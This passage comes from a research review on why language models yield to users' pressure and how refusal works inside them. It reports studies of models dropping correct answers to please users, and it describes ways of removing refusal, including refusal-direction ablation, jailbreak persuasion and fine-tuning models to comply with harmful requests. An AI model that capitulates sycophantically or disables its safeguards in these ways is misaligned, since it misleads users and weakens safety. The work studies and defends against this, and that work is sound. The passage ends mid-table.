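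SFT and preference data had the same average score for SmolLM3. Preference data scored somewhat higher for OLMo 3 and lower for Tülu 3. But SFT exposed the models to far more examples than preference tuning did, about 43 times as many for SmolLM3, 17 times for OLMo 3 and 7 times for Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT datasets.

Yang and colleagues call this suggestive, not causal. A high score means that an example activates the direction, but they did not retrain a model to test whether such examples make it more sycophantic. The direction may also partly track a friendly, personal style, because the highest-scoring dataset for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 consists of maths problems about named people. A typical response calculates what a family will spend at a swimming pool and contains no flattery.

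Counting examples also treats SFT, in which a model learns to copy a response, as equivalent to preference optimisation, in which it learns the difference between two responses. In all three models, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones on average. A small dataset that consistently favours one side could change a model more than a large one that contains some sycophantic text.

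Preferences may have shaped the SFT data as well. Commercial models already tuned on preferences wrote a sizable portion of it, so raters' liking for agreement could pass into the data through those models' answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this.

### Pressure from a group

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, studied a different kind of pressure, in which several other models agree on a wrong answer. They chose multiple-choice humanities questions that the model under test answered correctly with more than 80% confidence, and showed it arguments for one wrong answer from three other models. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct yielded on 76% of questions when these arguments appeared in the user's message and on 98% when they appeared as its own earlier turns. A single insistent user got it to yield on 44%. (These figures record whether the model's internal state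 late in the network was closer to the pattern for the wrong answer than to the pattern for the correct one. They are not counts of written answers.)

Comparing base and Instruct versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models helps test whether the tendency was there before preference tuning. On questions that both versions could answer correctly, the base model yielded to the arguments at least as often as the Instruct model in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the arguments appeared as the model's own earlier turns, Qwen's base model yielded on 92.0% of questions and its Instruct model on 37.9%. When they appeared in the user's message, both yielded on only 4.8%.

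This is good evidence that models can defer to a group without any preference tuning. It doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the Instruct models had also been through SFT. The base models may also have yielded more because they were less sure of their answers, even above the 80% threshold, rather than because they gave the group's claims more weight.

To find where the pressure acts, Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching. They ran the model on the same question with and without the group's arguments, then copied the internal state at a single layer from the run without the arguments into the run with them. Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 did nothing, presumably because later layers draw on the arguments again. Copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability of the correct answer. The pressure therefore acts between layers 14 and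 18 of 32. Attention, the part of the network that draws on earlier text, accounted for nearly all of the effect.

This patching was done on the Instruct versions of Llama and Mistral, not on base models. The evidence for base models is weaker and comes from reading off the favoured answer at each layer. In the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, the base model began to favour the wrong answer within two layers of where the Instruct version did. A shared mechanism is plausible, but confirming it would require patching the base models.

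Another experiment on Llama counts against a dedicated mechanism for giving way. Kumarappan and Mujoo took the internal features that group pressure had changed most and reset them to their normal values. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 22 points, mostly because of the reset to features that the pressure had weakened rather than strengthened. This suggests that pressure mainly suppresses the model's own reasoning. But the probability of the correct answer rose by only 3.5 points, so these features leave much of the effect unexplained.

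The most effective remedy was one dissenter who argued for the correct answer. It cut yield from 76% to 5% when the arguments were in the user's message, and from 98% to 25% when they appeared as the model's own turns. Stating the correct answer without arguing for it gave 80% to 90% of the benefit. An instruction to be sceptical of what other models say worked almost as well on the attack it described, but cut yield by only 14 points when a false claim came without a group. The dissenter remedy has limited practical use because the dissenter has to be right, and anyone who could reliably supply a correct one would have little need for the other models.

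### A sycophantic character in early pretraining

If models learn from human text to yield, they should be able to represent a sycophantic character well before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for such a character in 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model continue text about a character with a given trait and text about a character with the opposite trait. The difference between the model's average internal states in the two cases is a direction called a persona vector. The four traits they studied were sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humour.

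A usable sycophancy vector appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. It may have existed earlier, but the method works only once a model can write coherent text. Adding vectors from these early checkpoints to the finished Instruct model's internal state still made it more sycophantic. The vectors kept changing direction, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions (identical directions would score 1). A second model, Apertus-8B, gave similar results.

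Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed, but the evidence on yielding does not go that far. OLMo 3 also has a vector for evil, which does not imply that it is inclined to harm people. A model has to represent flattery somehow to write dialogue for a flatterer. A vector found early in training shows that the model can represent flattery, but not how readily a user's objection brings the behaviour out.

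The effect of DPO shows how far the two can come apart. Adding the sycophancy vector had less effect on OLMo 3 after DPO than after SFT, yet over the same stage the model's scores rose on all three of Yang and colleagues' tests. The weaker effect is also awkward for West and Aydin's alignment paradox, which predicts that such a push works better on a better-aligned model. (The push did work better after SFT than before it, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute that to the method working more easily on instruction-tuned models.)

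### Safety data inside the SFT stage

A tendency that exists before preference tuning may still have come from safety tuning, because developers include safety data in SFT. The SFT data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 contains three safety collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The jump in social sycophancy at SFT coincides with the models' main early exposure to safety examples, but also with their exposure to much more ordinary instruction data.

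Yang and colleagues scored individual datasets on the sycophancy direction. For OLMo 3, all three safety collections score below the SFT average. For Tülu 3, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak also score below the average, but CoCoNot has the fourth-highest score of any dataset, about three times the SFT average. CoCoNot's high score could mean that some safety examples teach the model to placate users, or only that the examples are politely worded.

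SmolLM3 provides better evidence that safety data isn't needed. Judging by their names, none of the SFT datasets that Yang and colleagues list for it is a safety collection, yet SFT raised its social sycophancy by 35 points, more than for either of the other models. Unless its general chat data contains many refusals, ordinary instruction data can produce this behaviour without safety data.

The best evidence that the tendency to yield to rebuttals is inherited comes from the base models, which had not yet been through safety fine-tuning. But an inherited tendency can still grow during tuning, and on medical questions Tülu 3's tendency to yield rose from 61% to 80% at SFT. By the definition used here, that increase is an installed weakness if an adversary can exploit it. Nobody has run these tests on a copy of Tülu 3 trained without the safety examples, so it is unknown whether those examples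 contributed to the increase.

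## What changes between the base model and the tuned model

Base models gave way to between 59% and 78% of the rebuttals in Yang and colleagues' tests, which suggests that models learn to yield during pretraining. Other researchers have found base models that hardly yield at all. A base model should yield about as readily as its tuned versions if they inherited the tendency from it, but should resist if fine-tuning created the tendency. The results conflict partly because deference and capitulation seem to have different origins, and partly because the share of answers that a model changes is a poor measure of how much a user has influenced it.

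### Influence and confidence

Yao and colleagues designed their study to separate influence from confidence. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models tuned from it. For OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B, they had a checkpoint after every stage of post-training. For Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, they had the base and the released Instruct model. The Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 lineages share the Llama 3.1 base. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; ARC-Challenge, on school science; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; and a dataset from Sharma and colleagues.

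Each model answered a question by itself and then again with one extra sentence that named an option. The researchers wrote 40 such sentences, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how forcefully they spoke. From the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters, they calculated the gap (the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one, in log-probability) and the push (how much the suggestion reduces that lead). A flip occurs when the suggested answer becomes the most probable one, which requires a push at least as large as the gap. A push that large usually produces a flip, but occasionally a third option becomes the most probable. To study deference, Yao and colleagues used questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, and suggested a wrong answer.

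Their measurements for Llama 3.1 supply realistic numbers for a worked case. The 70-billion-parameter base model typically prefers its answer to its second choice by 3.5 nats, and the 8-billion Instruct model by 5.0. A user who says "I think the answer is B" moves models of both sizes by 2 to 4 nats. Suppose that B is each model's second choice and that the push is 4 nats for both:

| Model | Gap before | Odds for its own answer | Gap after | Odds for its own answer | Flip? |
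|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 3.5 | 33 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.6 to 1 | Yes |
| 8B Instruct | 5.0 | 148 to 1 | 1.0 | 2.7 to 1 | No |

The user's sentence multiplied the odds in favour of B by about 55 in both models, but only the base model changed its answer. The same effect appears in flip rates over many questions. Suppose a base model favours the correct answer on five questions, by gaps of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A push of 3.5 from the user flips three of those answers. If tuning doubles the gaps, the same push flips only one. The flip rate falls from 60% to 20%, although the user's claim carries as much weight as before.

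In Yao and colleagues' tests, post-training widened the typical gap between a model's answer and its second choice by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the lineage and dataset. Accuracy did not rise to match. OLMo 2 answered 56% of the MMLU questions correctly before tuning and 57% after it. Yet the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 89% or more. A wide gap also makes wrong answers harder to correct, so a low flip rate is not in itself a sign of good judgement.

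To allow for this, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's correctly answered questions into fifths by how firmly the model held each answer, and compared models where their gaps were similar.

### Deference comes before tuning

All the base models moved towards a suggested answer, on every dataset. They also ranked the sources of suggestions in much the same order as the tuned models did. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons, such as a professor against a stranger who is nearly always wrong, or a confident user against a hesitant one. Over five lineages and four datasets, the same sentence had more influence on both the released model and its base in 196 of 200 cases. Both base and tuned models usually gave more weight to a user who insisted than to one who spoke tentatively but, oddly, less weight to a professor who insisted than to one who said the same thing without insisting.

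This is good evidence that tuning does not create deference, but much of the effect in base models may have little to do with trust. A sentence that mentions an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's recommendation. In the base models, a recommendation from a professor or the user added only about one nat to the effect of a mention, and one from a stranger known to be unreliable added roughly nothing.

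Tuning changed the size of the effect more than the order. In the released versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, a claim from a professor or the user added two to four nats to the effect of a mention. The Llama 3.1 lineage, including Tülu 3, stayed about the same as its base. Tuned models also began to discount sources described as unreliable, though usually not by much. Some tuning recipes therefore strengthen deference, which could make deference a weakness introduced by tuning. But they also widen the gaps, so in a single turn the tuned models tend to flip less often than their bases.

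### Capitulation mostly comes after it

The results change when the user objects after the model has answered. Yao and colleagues told models only that their answer seemed wrong, without giving a reason or an alternative, and measured how often they dropped a correct answer. They gave each base model the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's) of its tuned counterpart. OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left three base models to measure.

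These three models mostly kept their answers. When their MMLU answers were grouped into fifths by how firmly they held them, they dropped 20% or fewer in every fifth except Qwen2.5's two least firmly held. They dropped almost none of the answers they held most firmly. The released models dropped over half of their loosely held answers, and Llama 3.1 Instruct dropped nearly all of them. Even in the most firmly held fifth, the released models dropped between 6% and 52%. Wherever Yao and colleagues could measure the base model, its tuned versions dropped answers more often than it did at similar levels of firmness, so greater uncertainty can't explain the difference.

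Preference optimisation did not consistently increase capitulation. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint, which had not yet been trained on preference data, capitulated most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, and again to the final Instruct model.

An objection is more effective when it names another answer. The table compares the effect of saying "I think the answer is [wrong letter]" before the question and after the model's reply.

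| When the user names a wrong answer | Share of correct answers that tuned models changed to it |
|---|---|
| Before the model answers | 12% to 52% |
| After the model has answered | 61% to 100% |

Models rarely changed firmly held answers in the first turn, but in the second, firmness did little to stop most models from changing their answers. OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers after each stage of tuning, and Mistral Instruct and Llama 3.1 Instruct gave up nearly all of theirs. Yao and colleagues argue that a model weighing evidence would be harder to move when it had been more certain, so they call this behaviour compliance.

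The Llama 3.1 base model also complies by that test. When an objection named another answer, the model switched to it on about half the questions, regardless of how firmly it had held its own. The claim that models don't capitulate before tuning therefore holds much better for objections that offer no alternative than for those that do.

Qwen2.5 Instruct is the exception among tuned models. It changed nearly all of its low-confidence answers to agree with the user, but only about a quarter of its highest-confidence ones. It changed these high-confidence answers less often than its base model did. Tuning a model for conversation evidently doesn't have to teach it to abandon high-confidence answers. Yao and colleagues could not tell which part of Qwen's training made the difference.

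The base models may also hold steady because they have had little training in conversation. A base model may not treat an objection as a reason to reconsider, and may repeat the letter that already appears in the transcript. If so, tuning taught the model to take part in the exchange, and a tendency from pretraining could then lead it to change its answer.

### Two papers on misleading cues

Two papers led by Prakhar Gupta, three months apart, are relevant to that possibility and at first seem to contradict each other. Both used multiple-choice questions with a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. Some cues were suggestions from the user, while others were irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong labels, or false records of the model's own earlier answer.

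In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (July 2026), Gupta, Zhang and colleagues counted the questions on which a model switched from the correct answer to the cued one.

| Model family | Flips in the base model | Flips in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
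| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models flipped at most 4% as often as their tuned versions. Gupta and colleagues concluded that tuning largely shapes how susceptible a model is. Qwen2.5 showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because its base model had already learned a good deal about being an assistant. Its developers used earlier Instruct models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it.

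They also checked the base models' internal states for signs of the tendency. They ran the prompts on which a tuned model had flipped or held firm through its base model, and tested how well the base model's internal state separated the two groups. The score was the chance of ranking a random flipped prompt above a random resisted one, where 0.5 is chance level. In the four families other than Qwen2.5, adding the cue raised the average score by only 0.01 to 0.09. This weak result is not conclusive, because the base model might be susceptible on different questions from the tuned model. When the cue was a suggestion from the user, it raised the score by 0.17, so the base models' internal states did reflect the kind of pressure that Yao and colleagues studied.

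Comparing how often base and tuned models flip is difficult because a model can flip only on a question it first answers correctly, and base models perform badly on prompts written for an assistant. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave each base model the same prompts as its tuned counterpart. They reported that four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in chat format even without a cue, so those four had few correct answers that could flip.

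Most of the base models followed cues often when the same questions came as plain text. In chat format, tuning seemed to increase cue-following in four of the six models, but in plain text the increase vanished or reversed in three of those four. On plain-text questions that both the base and tuned versions could answer, tuning significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six models. Tuning raised it from 33% to 43% in OLMo 2, but the rise was no longer significant when the researchers scored the written answers instead of the letter probabilities.

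In the July results, among questions that OLMo 2 could answer without a cue, the base model flipped on 5.3% and the SFT model on 57.7%, so a shortage of correct answers does not fully explain the results. The same base model followed cues on a third of questions in plain text, so the format seems to affect whether it yields as well as whether it knows the answer. But the two percentages come from different selections of cues and questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

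### An old mechanism in a new format

*Many Biases, One Circuit* also offers an explanation of what tuning does, based on attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on as it writes. The researchers ran a tuned model with a misleading cue, then reset individual heads to the output they had given without the cue. In three models, resetting eight heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the answers that the cue had changed, across four kinds of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In a fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

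To test whether tuning had built this mechanism, they copied some of the base model's weights for these heads into the tuned model. If tuning had created the behaviour by changing those weights, restoring the old ones should have removed it. The tuned model still followed cues about as often as before. The difference between the two models must therefore lie mostly elsewhere, perhaps in the information that reaches these heads.

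A small amount of tuning was enough to bring out the behaviour in chat format. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1's base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no misleading cues. On questions where a tuned model had flipped, these lightly tuned models gave the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 80% for the full SFT version of Tülu 3, which was trained on 939,000 examples. But the lightly tuned models also answered fewer questions correctly without a cue, so some of their cued answers may have been guesses rather than cases where the model knew the correct answer and abandoned it.

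Even without further training, eight turns of unrelated dialogue before the question made the base model follow cues more often. On 41 test items, it changed its answer on 46% when the dialogue had user and assistant roles, and on none when the same text appeared without them. The items came from only 11 questions and the researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result fits the idea that learning to act as an assistant brings out a tendency the base model already has.

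In Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, cues had more influence after the final round of reinforcement learning than after DPO in 12 of 13 tests. On one test set, the probability of the cued answer rose by about 5 percentage points for Tülu 3 8B. When the cue was a suggestion from the user, swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints transferred 61% to 73% of the difference. The first control experiment for Tülu 3 failed a standard the researchers had set in advance, because swapping some random sets of layers transferred nearly as much. Those sets included a layer with an important attention head, and 20 new sets without that layer transferred less than 30%.

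Capitulation may use some of the same components. When a user challenged a correct answer and the model withdrew it, resetting the relevant heads restored the answer in 75% of cases for Gemma 2 2B and 44% for Llama 3.1 8B. A behaviour that appears only after tuning can therefore still depend partly on components from pretraining. But this evidence comes mostly from multiple-choice questions. When models wrote free-form answers, resetting the same heads reversed only 16% of the changed answers in Gemma and 7% in Llama, where resetting random heads reversed almost as many.

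### Why results on base models disagree

Much of the disagreement about base models comes from the kind of pressure each study applied. Yao and colleagues objected to answers without giving a reason. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals often argued for a wrong answer, and half of them came before the question, a position in which base models are known to defer. A base model could easily keep most of its answers in the first test and abandon most in the second. But the kind of pressure can't account for every difference, because Yao and colleagues cite work by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters dropped about half of their answers under a bare challenge.

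Format also matters, although the studies seem to disagree about its effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* found that a chat template nearly stopped most base models from answering correctly, while Yao and colleagues found that it made little difference. The results probably differ because Yao and colleagues began the assistant's reply with "Answer:", which left the model little to do except supply a letter. Without that help, a base model may continue the text without answering. A researcher could then mistake its failure to answer for resistance, or discard the reply and judge the model only on the remaining replies, which would be unrepresentative.

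Answer probabilities avoid that difficulty, but they give the model a preferred letter even if it would not have written one. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, the preferred letter matched the written answer on 94% to 100% of prompts for tuned models, but only 60% to 93% for base models in plain text. Yao and colleagues found closer agreement, at least 98.5% in nearly all of their tests. Written replies are closer to what a user sees, but someone has to judge them, and a base model's reply may be too muddled to classify.

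With these differences taken into account, tuned models inherit deference from the base model, and probably also the tendency to yield to a detailed argument. Fine-tuning is the more likely source of yielding to objections that come with no argument, although only a few base models have been tested fairly on this.

### Neutral preference data

The contrast between Tülu 3 and OLMo shows that preference optimisation can raise or lower capitulation. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* partly explains why. The researchers chose 1,000 questions that all 49 of their models could answer, then challenged each correct answer. Eleven of the challenges named no alternative answer, and six named a wrong one. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models changed to incorrect ones.

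| Checkpoint | No alternative named | Wrong answer named |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, after SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, after DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 33.0% | 94.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 11.4% | 71.4% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 7.0% | 61.2% |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 5.3% | 65.7% |

The much-quoted doubling of capitulation in OLMo 3 occurs only when the user names no alternative answer. When the user names one, the SFT model already gives way almost every time. The results for Tülu 3 agree with Yao and colleagues' finding that DPO reduced its capitulation. The final round of reinforcement learning made Tülu 3 more responsive to cues in a single turn but slightly less likely to drop an answer after a challenge that named no alternative, so the two behaviours can move in opposite directions.

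OLMo 3's preference data does not obviously train the model to capitulate to users. Only 4% of the examples have more than one turn, and only 11 involve a user correcting a fact. Chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When just one of the two responses endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

In half of the data, a large Qwen3 model wrote every chosen response and a very small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to 13.6% of the challenges that named no alternative, while the small one gave in to 0.6%. DPO trains on the contrast between the two, so the student seems to become more like the large model in general, including in its tendency to give in, even though none of the examples show it. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the two teachers' capitulation rates accounted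 for about three quarters of the variation among students (R² = 0.76).

Larger models write better answers and also tend to capitulate more, so answer quality could explain the correlation. One pair of OLMo 2 teachers, in which the smaller model capitulated more often, helps to separate the two. The student initially gave in to 12.5% of challenges. This rose to 17.9% when the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones, and fell to 11.9% when the roles were reversed. This is a single pair, but it suggests that the teachers' habits matter as well as their size.

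This both supports and complicates the reward-driven view. Preference optimisation can strengthen capitulation, but it can do so even if nobody preferred an agreeable answer. A developer who inspected the data for flattery would have found nothing to remove, and removing the 60,000 examples that a detection method rated most suspicious did not help.

### Teaching a model when to yield

Training a model simply to resist users' suggestions is not a good remedy, because users are often right. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, reducing Gemma's attention to a suggestion removed 75% of the harm from wrong suggestions and 76% of the benefit from correct ones.

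Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, found a similar trade-off in preference training. They wanted a model to resist bare pressure, follow a reliable source, and ignore a source that is right only half the time. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an already post-trained model, on preferences that did not depend on a source's reliability. A weight controlled how strongly the training rewarded updating. The table gives the share of correct responses in each situation, including after later training with explicit reliability figures.

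| Training | Resists bare pressure | Follows a reliable source | Ignores a useless source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Weight of 0 on updating | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Weight of 0.5 | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Weight of 2 | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Examples that state reliability | about 74% | 100% | 100% |

Without information about a source's reliability, the model could become stubborn or gullible, but it could not learn when to switch answers. The successful training used examples in which a source stated how often it was right, and the correct response was to switch only if that figure exceeded the model's own confidence. A model that is 80% sure should switch for a source that is right 90% of the time, but not for one that is right 75% of the time. After preference optimisation on these examples, the model made the right decision in 84% of cases, compared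 with 50% after SFT on the same correct responses.

Along with the improvement, the training appears to have created a weakness. The model learned to trust whatever figure the source gave for its own record. When an independent audit contradicted that figure, the trained model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A dishonest source could exploit this by exaggerating its record. The training was meant to reduce sycophancy, not to teach refusal, but the before-and-after comparison is unusually direct. It shows that a defence against one kind of pressure can make a model more vulnerable to another.

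### The missing comparison

None of these studies isolates the effect of safety data. The released checkpoints compared by Yao and colleagues and in the two papers on misleading cues differ in every kind of training example, not just safety data.

Some of the experiments suggest that safety data is unnecessary. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, 200 code examples were enough to make Llama 3.1's base model follow cues in chat format about as often as the full SFT model. Those examples presumably contain few or no refusals. With half of the prompts in OLMo 3's preference data, swapping which teacher wrote the chosen responses reduced the student's capitulation rate from more than a third to under 1%, though it also damaged the model, whose MMLU accuracy fell from 58% to 39%. Both runs used the same prompts, so the presence of any safety prompts among them can't alone explain the difference.

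Safety data may still add to a behaviour that ordinary data can produce on its own. Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT, when its developers introduced safety examples along with the other training data. To tell whether those examples raised the capitulation rate, lowered it or had no effect, researchers would need to compare the model with a copy trained without them.

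## Whether refusal is a separate switch inside the model

Researchers can examine how safety training works inside a finished model, even without a copy of Tülu 3 trained on everything except the safety data. When a model answers a harmful request, its internal state may look the same as it does for a harmless one, in which case the model failed to recognise the harm. A simple distribution-shift account predicts this failure when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form. Alternatively, the internal state may mark the request as harmful and the model may comply anyway, in which case the fault lies in the link between recognition and refusal.

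### How researchers find a direction

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Researchers find a direction for refusal in the same way as one for sycophancy, by subtracting one average internal state from another:

refusal direction = average state for refused prompts − average state for answered prompts

Suppose a state has only two numbers, one that rises with refusal and one that rises with the length of the prompt. If the averages are (5, 2) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones, the direction is their difference, (4, 0). Length doesn't affect the direction because its average is the same in both sets. Any other difference between the sets would affect it, so the direction may represent something besides refusal.

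Researchers test a refusal direction by adding it to the model's internal state, which should make the model refuse harmless requests, and by removing it, which should make the model answer harmful ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) describes both checks. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also tried random vectors to check that the extra refusals came from the refusal direction, since any large disturbance might disrupt a model's behaviour.

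Using this method, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal in chat models, and that removing it disables refusal with little effect on other abilities. The alignment paradox depends on this kind of clean separation between refusal and other abilities. However, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Adding any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), so the different kinds seem to share an underlying mechanism.

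### Refusal in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Qi and colleagues, argues from a study of Gemma and Llama 2 models and their base versions that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A refusal usually opens with stock words such as "I'm sorry", and after such an opening even a base model would probably go on to refuse. If a reply opens without such words, safety training does much less to stop the model from complying.

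A model's internal state may still contain a clear signal of harm partway through a harmful reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through replies, and read the model's internal state there. Harmful and harmless replies became easier to tell apart as they grew longer, but the signal was much weaker in the ordinary words of the reply. The model may compute the signal only when the marker prompts it to start a new turn, so the result doesn't show that the model represents the harm continuously while it writes.

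### Recognition without refusal

A refusal direction is usually found by comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so the direction could represent either harm or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying cases where three chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) mistakenly answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones.

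They read the internal state at the end of the user's message and again after the markers that follow it, just before the reply begins. At each point, they checked whether the states for the mistakes were closer to the average for refused harmful requests or the average for answered harmless ones.

| Mistake | At the end of the user's message, closer to | Just before the reply, closer to |
|---|---|---|
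| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The state at the end of the message therefore mostly tracks harm, and the state just before the reply mostly tracks the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues calculated a direction from each point. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, so they are nearly unrelated.

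To test whether the harm and refusal directions have different effects, researchers asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and told them to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction shifted the replies towards "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The refusal direction seems to push a model towards negative words whatever the question, while the harm direction changes its assessment of whether the request is harmful.

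How strongly recognising harm leads to refusal also varies between models. Adding the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, nearly as many as adding the refusal direction did. In the other two models, adding the harm direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction.

### Which attacks leave recognition intact

Zhao and colleagues turned their harm measure into a detector that flags a request when the model's internal state is closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. The table shows the percentage that the detector flagged of the harmful requests each model had answered.

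| Model | No attack | Optimised nonsense strings | Adversarial templates | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.3 | 91.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 54.6 | 100.0 | 53.5 | 75.0 |

Nonsense strings are very unlike ordinary safety data, yet the model nearly always recognised harmful requests despite them. This counts against the simplest distribution-shift account, in which an unfamiliar form hides the harm. Distribution shift could still explain the failure to refuse, because the model seems to have learned the link between recognition and refusal from examples too, and that link could fail on unfamiliar inputs. In that case, the model's grasp of what is harmful would have generalised well, and only its habit of acting on it would have generalised badly.

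Persuasion interfered more with the recognition of harmful requests, at least in the two Llama models. In more than half of the successful attempts on Llama 2, the model's internal state represented the request as harmless. This fits the argument that some jailbreaks work because the model represents a harmful request as harmless, and that it would refuse if it represented the request correctly.

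But a simpler explanation may be that recognition depends on whether the harmful wording is still in the prompt. A nonsense string leaves the original request there, whereas persuasion rephrases it. The columns also cover different sets of requests, because each includes only those that the model answered.

The paper's conclusions give too little attention to the results for requests without any attack. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of these requests were not represented as harmful. Some were probably borderline cases, but the models seem to have simply failed to recognise harm often enough that distribution shift could still explain many failures.

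Changing the format of the answer can also weaken refusal, without social pressure. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reports that questions about hazardous knowledge activate the refusal direction less when the model must answer with a letter. The evidence is clearer for Qwen3 8B than for Llama 3.1 8B. This agrees with Mou and colleagues' finding that models do worse at choosing between answers than at refusing direct requests.

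### A late change in reasoning models

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason before answering. They trained a simple classifier on 256 examples to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time on held-out data. They then applied it at every point in the reasoning.

In poorly protected models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning and reached a plateau about as high as in well-protected models. It then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, a drop that Yin and colleagues call the refusal cliff. Models that did well on safety tests showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop became smaller and the models refused more often, so something in the reasoning contributed to the later compliance.

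They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest drops also worked well, even with just 700 of about 40,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers from two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, which learned to reason from a stronger model's output.

| Training | Direct requests, 8B | Direct requests, 7B | Adversarial requests, 8B | Adversarial requests, 7B |
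|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Full safety set | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

That the model could be repaired so easily suggests it could already recognise harmful requests. The classifier can't confirm this, because Yin and colleagues trained it on refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones. A high score in the middle of the reasoning could therefore mean either that the model recognises harm or that it is preparing to refuse. They also didn't test whether the heads that suppress refusal came from reasoning training, safety training or pretraining.

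### Models retrained to comply

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) made Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comply with harmful requests in three ways and compared the resulting models. They used supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and removal of the refusal direction. All three methods produced models that complied almost completely.

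When asked to judge the same requests, the models trained by reinforcement learning still rated them as policy violations that a safe assistant should refuse, about as strongly as the original models did. The models trained on harmful answers largely lost this judgement. Removing the refusal direction weakened it in Qwen but had little effect in Llama.

Kabir and Tiganj then asked the models to reflect on safety before answering. The table shows how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5.

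| Training | Qwen2.5, direct | Qwen2.5, after reflection | Llama 3.1, direct | Llama 3.1, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
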